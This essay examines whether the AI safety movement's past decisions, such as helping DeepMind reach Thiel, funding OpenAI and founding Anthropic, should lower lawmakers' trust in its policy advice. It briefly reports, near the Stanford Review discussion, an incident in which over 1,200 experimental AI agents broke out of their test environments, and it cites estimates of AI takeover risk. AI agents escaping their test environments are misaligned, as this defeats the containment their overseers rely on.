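# The AI safety movement's strategic record as an argument against its policy advice

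## The AI safety movement, its policy advice and the disputed decisions

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, organisations and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Its members advise governments on how to regulate AI. Some of them also helped to start, fund, staff or govern OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the frontier companies (the firms that train the most capable AI models). Critics argue that people who warn about AI made several large decisions that helped the companies they were worried about, so lawmakers should trust them less when they recommend laws.

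Opponents of AI regulation make this argument, and so do some people inside the movement who want it to change course. The fullest hostile version is *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a Palladium magazine essay that calls the movement's record of steering AI "abysmal".

### Who belongs to the movement

Much of the AI safety movement's money and many of its people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and argument. But many effective altruists give to malaria charities or campaign for farm animals and have nothing to do with AI. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to the issue from academic research. The AI safety movement also has older roots in the rationalist community, which grew up online around the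 essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gives away money that Dustin Moskovitz made by co-founding Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helps fund a second grant-maker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men also hold investments in Anthropic (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*).

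Other members work inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, for instance, leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. He has said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Independent researchers work at places such as MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Landau-Taylor lists Pause AI, the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the movement's campaigners and lobbyists. People move between these jobs quite freely. Paul Christiano, for example, has worked at OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and evaluated AI models for the US government.

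AI safety experts disagree a lot, including about the movement's own mistakes. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, found no consensus on what those mistakes were. Some said the movement had been wrong to support the leading AI companies because this fed race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care in case rivals get ahead. Others thought the mistake was campaigning for a pause in AI development. With only 17 interviewees, none of them from MIRI, the interviews can't show how common each view is. But the disagreement makes it awkward to treat the movement's judgment as if it were one person's.

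### What its members ask of lawmakers

The AI safety movement has no common platform. Its 2026 proposals range from rules that some AI company leaders would welcome to a permanent ban on what those companies are trying to build.

Outside testing has the broadest support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to require that government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models. He also wants every frontier company to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly an employee's access and check whether the company's safety practices work as described. The AI Futures Project, which wants AI to advance much more slowly than Amodei does, supports both ideas, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

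Amodei would also require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The AI Futures Project also supports this. Christiano asks developers to share evidence about risks, and about how well their countermeasures work, before any law requires it.

Legal liability for developers whose models do serious harm is an older demand. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The five principles for legislation that Amodei set out in November 2026 do not include liability.

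A coordinated slowdown has wide support, but its supporters mean very different things by it. Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. He also wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. By their modelling, Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but they think that making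 the risk very small needs many years.

The most drastic proposal is a ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would impose one. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on the most advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar are progressive politicians who did not come out of the AI safety movement, but several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer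 speaking for himself.

Anyone who tells Congress to discount "the movement's advice" has to say which advice, because people in the movement disagree about whether to pause AI development.

### The disputed decisions

The same few episodes come up whenever people argue about the record:

- 2010: Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave them their first major investment, according to *A guide to the AI tribes*.
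- 2015: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, months after Musk and Sutskever had attended a conference on AI safety.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board.
- 2017 to 2021: Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.
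- 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a safer competitor.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board, whose members included the effective altruist Helen Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive; he was back within days.
- September 2026: Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Landau-Taylor describes most of these as "a series of own goals". Hardly anyone disputes that the events took place, but people disagree about what they caused and whether those involved could have known better at the time.

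Christiano's appointment is the only one of these decisions whose outcome nobody yet knows. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a full seat on its own board and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

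Two months later, he had raised his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in the following year to about 10 percent, and he said of the companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His board seat has evidently not kept him quiet, which has some value, but it is unclear whether it lets him change what OpenAI does. Serving on the board is a bet much like the one Open Philanthropy made in 2017, that a worried person does more good inside the company than outside it.

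These decisions and their results make up the movement's strategic record, which covers its members' funding, founding, hiring and governing. Its forecasting record, how well its members' predictions about AI came true, is a separate subject. The 2017 grant belongs to the strategic record, where the question is whether $30 million and a board seat made OpenAI any more careful. An example of a forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly even odds that AI would transform the world economy by about 2050. Two years later she moved the date to about 2040. Her forecast can be judged by when the transformation happens, if it does.

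A person can forecast well and still choose a bad strategy. Someone who saw in 2010 how powerful AI would become might still have been wrong to help an AI company find its first big investor. The charge against the movement is more serious if its forecasts were good, because its members then knew better than most people what they were helping to build. Landau-Taylor, who also separates forecasts from strategy, sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but he argues that the movement's political strategy would fail even if all its premises about the technology were true.

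### Why the record matters now

For most of the past decade, this dispute was among people who knew each other. It became a national political issue in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives". Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and the Sanders–Casar bill followed within weeks. President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight, and on 29 September he instead had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies police themselves with the help of outside evaluators and independent board oversight. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who signed, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"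 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Whether AI firms should police themselves or be regulated by statute is therefore still unsettled, and one way to defeat a statute is to discredit the people who want it. Ough describes how this happened after Coxon's resignation. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that accounts belonging to people who warn of extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes, that those people and the AI firms shared overlapping networks of funders, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn owned stakes in Anthropic. Musk called the affair a "psy op". In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that the movement's proposals would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, and noted how heavily effective altruism had influenced the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics have interests too. *Who is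 behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) finds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the backlash. Those interests are a reason to check the critics' factual claims, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

Much of this is an accusation of bad faith, which is easier to answer than the argument from the record. Alexander (2026) answers it at length in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also shows that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This evidence seems decisive against the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch, but it doesn't answer the charge of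 poor judgment. It may even support that charge, because Amodei already feared superintelligence in 2013 and went on to run one of the companies closest to building it.

The company leaders have meanwhile started asking for a slower pace themselves. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Lotz (2026) reported this, along with Amodei's call for legislation, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, but Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. They suspect the true figure is slightly higher. OpenAI also wants to slow down, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in a section of *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

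Some of the people asking lawmakers to restrain the AI companies run those companies, which puts lawmakers in an odd position. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has made "many mistakes" in trying to lead the field without speeding it up. He also writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", so part of his case for being heard is the same history that his critics hold against him.

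## The argument from bad strategy to bad advice, premise by premise

The critics' argument from that history runs like this:

1. People in the AI safety movement made the disputed decisions.
2. The decisions turned out badly.
3. They turned out badly because of poor judgment, not bad luck.
4. The same judgment produces the movement's policy advice.
5. So lawmakers should trust that advice less.

Landau-Taylor reviews the episodes, calls the result "entirely predictable", and thinks it obvious that a campaign that sped up AI when its audience was tech magnates will do no better with legislators. Most other critics assert one or two of the premises and leave readers to supply the rest.

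The conclusion is only that the movement's advice is less likely to be right. Even if all four premises are true, the advice could still be right, and a lawmaker would have to decide how much to discount it.

Premise 1 is false wherever the people giving the advice took no part in the decisions. Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, but Yudkowsky only made an introduction, and Thiel invested. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, though Landau-Taylor holds the movement responsible because Yudkowsky's ideas inspired the founding team. That may be fair as history, but people have much less control over what others do with their ideas than over their own grants.

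Premise 2 is false if the decisions did good, or if much the same things would have happened without them. Premise 3 is false if a sensible person with the same information would have chosen the same way.

Premise 4 is false if the policy advice comes from different people than the strategy did, or from a different kind of thinking. One reason to believe the premise comes from the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), who argues in *EA Safety* that effective altruists are good at quantifying their uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. Such a habit would affect both grants and bills. But Rao bases his argument on the movement's style of reasoning, not on how its decisions turned out.

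### Whose standard defines failure

Judging that a decision turned out badly requires a standard for success, and the critics have different standards. Those who fear fast AI progress can call the movement's early help to DeepMind and OpenAI a failure. Those who welcome fast progress have to count that help as a success, perhaps as some of the most productive help any technology has received. They can say only that the movement failed by its own standards, because it wanted caution and got a race.

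Landau-Taylor judges the movement by its own goals. He thinks its campaign inspired "the greatest breakthroughs in AI of my lifetime", and he regards AI as a beneficial technology, so he is accusing the movement of incompetence more than of doing damage. This version of the argument still has some force, since people whose grants don't achieve what they intended may have the same trouble with statutes. But it also has the odd implication that a lawmaker who welcomed AI, and who believed the movement always brings about the opposite of what it intends, ought to vote for its bills.

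| Episode | Verdict of someone who fears fast AI progress | Verdict of someone who welcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders meet Thiel, 2010 | Failure, unless DeepMind would have found the money anyway or has been more careful than whoever would have led in its place | Success |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Failure: one more company in the race, and later the one that launched ChatGPT | Success, and a very large one |
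| Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat, 2017 | Failure, unless the seat made OpenAI more careful | The money was a success and the seat a nuisance |
| RLHF, 2017 to 2021 | Failure if it brought useful chatbots forward, partly offset if it made them better behaved | Success on both counts |
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Failure if it mainly added a competitor, success if it made its rivals more careful | Success, apart from Anthropic's lobbying for regulation |
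| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | A defensible aim and a failed attempt | A bad idea that luckily failed |
| Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board, 2026 | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Altman's dismissal doesn't fit the charge that the movement keeps helping the companies it fears, because people from the movement were trying to rein a company in. Someone who fears fast progress might fault how they did it and still approve of the aim. In the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI was planning to become a fully for-profit company, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that many people now thought events had vindicated the old board's fears about Altman. If those people were right, the board judged Altman correctly but still lost, so a critic who counts the episode as bad judgment needs to say which judgment was bad.

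Even someone who fears fast progress has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. *"Pessimization" Is Just Ordinary Failure*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that the right comparison is with whoever would have taken the movement's place, probably optimistic futurists who barely noticed the danger. By that comparison, the movement did much better than its replacement would have. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. It's also a low standard, because a movement can easily do better than people who barely noticed the danger and still have made an avoidable $30 million mistake.

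### When a layperson can rely on a track record

Most members of Congress can't judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, so they have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim expertise but disagree. The novice can look at five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and appraisals from people who can judge expertise, their interests or biases, and their track records.

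Goldman thought that past performance might be the best of the five. He argued that a novice can sometimes judge an expert's record without understanding the subject, because some claims are beyond a novice when an expert makes them but easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse decades ahead, but anybody can see whether it happens on the day. Similarly, I may have no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner, but I can tell whether it works after the technician leaves.

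Some of the movement's record passes this test. Anyone can see that OpenAI, a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy gave it money, became a huge commercial developer, and that Altman kept his job. A lawmaker can safely conclude that some people in the movement didn't get what they wanted.

A lawmaker can't check the larger charge, that AI is more dangerous today because of what the movement did. He would need to see a world in which DeepMind had no introduction to Thiel and Open Philanthropy kept its $30 million, and he can't observe that world the way he could observe a predicted eclipse. A layperson who accepts this part of the argument is trusting someone's account of a history that never happened, usually the critic's, so he has to choose an expert all over again.

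Goldman's novice is also choosing between two experts, and critics of the movement tend to forget the other one. A poor record on one side helps the novice choose only if the other side's is better. Lawmakers who stop listening to the Center for AI Safety will hear more from company lobbyists, investors and officials, who have records too. Landau-Taylor does assess one of the alternatives, the US government. He thinks its competence is low and declining, which is part of why he doubts that delaying AI would help. But he offers no reason to think that people who oppose regulating AI have judged it better.

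Goldman warned that agreement among experts means little if they are all repeating the same source. This counts against the movement, since many of its members read the same essays and share the same funders, and it makes the views of outsiders more valuable. In the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites against the charge of a sales pitch, 72 percent also said that research on AI safety deserved more priority. These researchers were mostly academics, and very few can have had anything to do with the disputed decisions. Some had presumably picked up their worries from the movement's writings, so they aren't fully independent either. Wanting more safety research is also a much weaker position than wanting a pause.

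### Three conclusions from the same record

People who agree that the record is bad disagree about what to do next.

Landau-Taylor concludes, roughly, that the movement should be ignored. He predicts that if campaigners convince Washington that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, the government will pay for military AI research, as he thinks it has done with every such technology for a century. The same researchers would then continue working towards superintelligence in government laboratories. He advises anyone who does fear AI to work on making institutions more competent in general.

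Landau-Taylor's own comparison undercuts his prediction. He likens the movement to the environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power stations. Those environmentalists chose a bad target, but they helped hold back a powerful technology in the country that had built the bomb. So a government can fund the military version of a technology and still regulate the civilian one very tightly. Washington might do both with AI, which would be worse than what AI safety campaigners want and different from what Landau-Taylor expects.

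Some readers rejected Landau-Taylor's advice even though they accepted his history. One, on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that the movement's leaders had made poor decisions and called the attempt to remove Altman "terribly executed". He still wanted AI to go slower, because he expected smaller disasters to come before any fatal one, and a slower pace would leave time to learn from them. Another, on LessWrong, objected that Landau-Taylor had misunderstood why people want to buy time, saying that most want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates whether government gets better or worse. Neither reader's case for going slower depends on whether the 2017 grant was wise.

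Some people inside the movement think that its mistake was backing AI companies, and that it should stop doing so and pay more attention to those who objected. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the writers Ben Hoffman and Adam Shimi had both asked whether the movement was too reluctant to challenge the companies, and Alexander had criticised the plan behind OpenAI. On this view, the record should lower trust in some members and raise it in others, which seems a more careful use of the evidence than writing off everyone who worries about AI. But it risks hindsight bias, because in any large group somebody will have objected to whatever went wrong. Someone who was right about OpenAI may also still be wrong about how to write a liability law.

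The record also leaves out people who held back. A researcher at ACS, a small group that studies AI alignment, wrote that he and his colleagues discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable at a retreat in early 2023, such as letting them write out their thinking. They didn't publish the ideas. ACS later had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he thinks publishing might have made them rich or famous. He argued that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. A list of the movement's seven best-known decisions therefore makes the movement look more reckless than it was, though nobody knows by how much.

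Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and has since left, thinks the AI safety movement should have no power until it accounts for its mistakes. In *What Just Happened?*, an August post, Ngo (2026) argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power". He thinks the same is true of communities that fail to hold those people to account.

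### Ngo's pessimization thesis

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of your goal, and he distinguishes three kinds. In direct pessimization, an enemy picks whatever will hurt you most. In indirect pessimization, you give other people the ideas or tools they use to bring about what you feared. In perverse pessimization, a group that nominally serves a goal works against it. Its members may fear success, for instance, because the group gives them an identity and the problem keeps the group going. Or they may rise within the group by defying its values, since that shows they are powerful enough to get away with it.

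Ngo gives early warnings about AI as one example of the indirect kind. The warnings convinced people that very powerful AI was possible but gave them little to do about it, so some of them founded AI companies.

The August 2026 post describes what happened next inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which it presents as closer to the perverse kind. Ngo argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made the companies' models more capable, and went on calling it alignment. He blames individuals' habit of justifying their projects by the difference they expected to make to the future. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person could nearly always find a story in which the prestigious job was also the helpful one. He also blames the group, which let bad versions of this reasoning go unchallenged because it was afraid to criticise powerful people and very ready to assume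 good faith. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. When he reread Shimi's post, he found that he had once voted it down heavily, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo's main example of this reasoning is the "overhang" argument. If AI progress is slow now only because few people are working on it, easy improvements will pile up, and someone will make them all at once when investment arrives. That could be dangerous, so it is safer to make some of them now. Ngo replies that people in the movement made this argument for whichever input they already wanted to speed up, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit the pace later. By the end they had found reasons to speed up nearly everything, and very little was left to limit the pace. He compares them to an investor who knows that the market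 is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts.

He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation. He also doesn't think alignment researchers are less ethical than other elites. He holds them to a higher standard because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of their size. His narrower claim avoids much of the trouble over standards, because he needs to show only that people got the opposite of what they said they wanted.

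His remedies are mostly about candour. People who make big decisions should say in public which beliefs the decision depends on, and then admit it if those beliefs prove false or announce that they have changed their minds. They should choose as if many others will copy them, and should sometimes walk away from money, prestige or power. He wants individuals, not a tribunal, to demand honest conversations about what happened and to let the answers guide whom they work for and fund.

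*"Pessimization" Is Just Ordinary Failure*, which predates the August post, criticises the concept itself. It argues that activists often lose because they take on hard problems against strong opposition. They also make mistakes, and opportunists borrow their cause. Outsiders then see activists near a disaster and conclude that they caused it. According to the essay, the term "pessimization" lets people who did nothing sneer at anyone who tried, without having to work out what went wrong. In his reply, Ngo agreed that the word was dangerous and could demoralise people, and said that if he couldn't specify the mechanisms more precisely, that should count heavily against it.

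His account of motivated reasoning is persuasive, partly because he was there and admits to doing it himself. The claim that the movement has a *tendency* to produce the opposite of its goals is weaker. A handful of people, many of whom knew each other well, made most of the disputed decisions, and several of those decisions led to others. Anthropic, for example, exists because its founders had been at OpenAI. The seven episodes are therefore much weaker evidence of a tendency than seven independent trials would be.

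Ngo is also talking about power, which is different from advice. A senator who hears a researcher argue for outside testing of AI models and then votes for it doesn't give the researcher any power. She would if the law let the researcher's friends decide who gets a testing licence. So Ngo's conclusion is less relevant to whether there should be licensed testers or embedded evaluators than to who they are, who appoints them and who can remove them. Supporters of outside testing could accept that conclusion and still want their bill.

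### Three arguments that people confuse with this one

Critics often mix the argument from the record with insults and accusations of conflicting interests and conspiracy. A good answer to one of these may not answer the others.

An abusive ad hominem attacks a person for something that has no bearing on whether he is right. Faine Greenwood's *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026) contains many of these attacks, including jokes about group houses, drugs and sex parties. Changing how alignment researchers live would not improve their advice on testing. Greenwood also makes substantive complaints. One is that experienced people who work on ordinary safety problems have lost funding and influence to people who study extinction. Another is that safety researchers go to the same parties as the company employees they are meant to keep in check.

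Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, attacks the character of effective altruists instead. Torres points to the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose career the philosopher William MacAskill helped to shape, and to the country house that an effective altruist organisation bought for $18.5 million. This is closer to the argument from the record, since trusting Bankman-Fried was an actual decision and a terrible one, but it would take many more steps to reach a conclusion about AI law.

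The charge of a conflict of interest is about what people stand to gain. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, November 2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. Goldman treats interests and track records as separate kinds of evidence. An interest pushes advice in a particular direction. If Williams is right, people with money or friends in Anthropic will ask for laws that are too weak, and lawmakers should correct for that by going further than the movement asks. Critics who suspect the companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors would correct in the other direction. Bad judgment doesn't push advice in any particular direction, so a lawmaker who accepts only the argument from the record has reason to be less sure of the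 movement's advice, but no reason to prefer stricter or weaker laws than it recommends.

The charge of a plot is that effective altruists coordinated in secret. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October 2026 investigation in the Stanford Review, Justin Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. His case rests on funding and personal ties. On 28 July 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations, a forum account and a 2016 conference talk, and Encode AI through its donors.

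These ties show a network, which nobody in it would deny, but they don't show a plan made in advance. Wang's own chronology begins a week before the letter, when OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had broken out of their test environments. People who already feared such an incident were bound to organise after it happened. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes a similar charge about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but concedes that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt".

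The charge of a plot is also hard to reconcile with the record of bad strategy. Wang describes effective altruists running a disciplined campaign across companies, charities and Congress, while Landau-Taylor describes them repeatedly hurting their own cause. The same people could be good at publicity and bad at strategy, but a critic who makes both charges should say that this is what they mean.

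### Uses in legislative fights

Opponents of AI laws often attack the movement, but much of what they say is a different argument from this one. California's SB 1047 is a good test case because the bill had clear links to the movement. Fortune (2024) noted that Dan Hendrycks, who supported the bill, ran the Center for AI Safety with money from Open Philanthropy. The bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million training their largest models, and would have required them to test for dangerous capabilities.

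The large companies that fought the bill mostly argued about its contents. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), opponents focused on the testing requirements and the harm they expected the bill to do to open-source software and startups. In lengthy letters to lawmakers, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

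Others did bring up the movement. Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, accused the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, of defending effective altruists' position. But Ball's objections were that unelected officials would write vague safety guidelines and that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, from the newsletter From the New World, said that Hendrycks's group had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed it. That argument is about who was behind the bill and how isolated they were, and it doesn't depend on anything that happened with DeepMind or the OpenAI grant.

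A third group called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that big AI companies wanted rules to shut out smaller rivals. Alexander answered this in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* by pointing to the companies' positions. Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came round after the drafters took up its suggestions, but OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, which makes it unlikely that the bill was a plot by the big companies.

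The charge about the record did appear that summer, from the left. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused people who warn of extinction of "doing their best to accelerate it". Whether that accusation is true does not depend on SB 1047.

The next fight was over federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Landau-Taylor's essay, which he aimed at the movement's lobbying of government, came out in January 2025, a few months before that fight started. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. But the administration's best-known attack during the fight was on motives. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulators and blamed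 it for the rush of state legislation. That accusation implies that Anthropic is shrewd, so it is nearly the opposite of a charge of bad judgment.

By September 2026 the dispute had widened from which government should regulate AI to whether any should, and the attacks had become ideological. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the ideology dangerous. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims the right to direct everyone else. These complaints are about what effective altruists believe and how much influence they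 have, so they would apply even if the movement had never made a bad grant.

Officials seldom use the record, probably in part because it would embarrass them. A government that wants America to dominate AI can hardly complain that effective altruists helped to build OpenAI and Anthropic. Petti, in Reason, avoids that problem by arguing about the policies themselves. He thinks a ban on uncontrolled AI research would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the tools to defend itself against misuse. A lawmaker can weigh that objection without judging the movement's past.

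## Early help to DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

In 2010 hardly any investor would pay for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do whatever a human mind can. Many of the people who took the idea seriously thought building AGI might end in disaster. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to these people for help.

Legg shared their worry. He and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of DeepMind. In 2011, a few months after co-founding DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he said maybe 5 percent, maybe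 50, and that nobody had a good estimate.

### The introduction to Thiel

Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, which Peter Thiel helped to fund. *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010. Legg already knew Yudkowsky and introduced Hassabis to him. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

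Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis opened with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight, then waited to discuss his company until the next day, when Thiel had him over to his house. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million, so they supplied about 70 percent of it. By Mallaby's account, Thiel got half the company, and Hassabis took the deal because "there was no plan B".

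Hassabis would probably have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, since he had prepared for a year and was going to be in the same building. The conference, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues organised, would have been harder to replace. In 2010 there were very few places where an unknown Londoner could announce that he was going to build AGI and have a billionaire in the audience take him seriously.

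At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding, would take too long to arrive. So people who feared AGI helped its builders reach an investor who wanted it sooner. From their own point of view, that seems worse than if Thiel had shared their fear.

### What Musk and Tallinn got for their money

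Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn fit the story better. Musk met Hassabis about two years after the Thiel deal, at a conference held by Thiel's fund, and later showed him round SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent AI could follow the colonists. Musk had not thought of this, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He put in $5 million, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, breaking his own rule against backing companies he didn't run. Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds but not the first, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

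By the time these investors put money into DeepMind, the company would have existed without them. Their defenders say they were buying influence over it, but they got very little. A 1 percent stake doesn't let anyone tell a company what to do. Musk, who wanted control, tried to buy DeepMind and failed. Hassabis told him he didn't have enough computing power. When Google bought the company in January 2014, Musk made a profit but no longer had a say as an investor.

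Musk's investment may even have helped Google to buy DeepMind. He bragged about his stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, whose views on AI he came to regard as a threat to humanity. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history suggests that this bragging may have been important in prompting Google to buy.

The other common defence is that DeepMind had other backers. LittleSis, a database of business connections, lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among its investors. But that list is weak evidence about who would have invested first. When DeepMind started, venture capitalists laughed at the idea of building human-level intelligence, according to The Wire's review of Mallaby's book. Somebody supplied the £600,000 that Thiel didn't, but it's doubtful that they would have done so without him.

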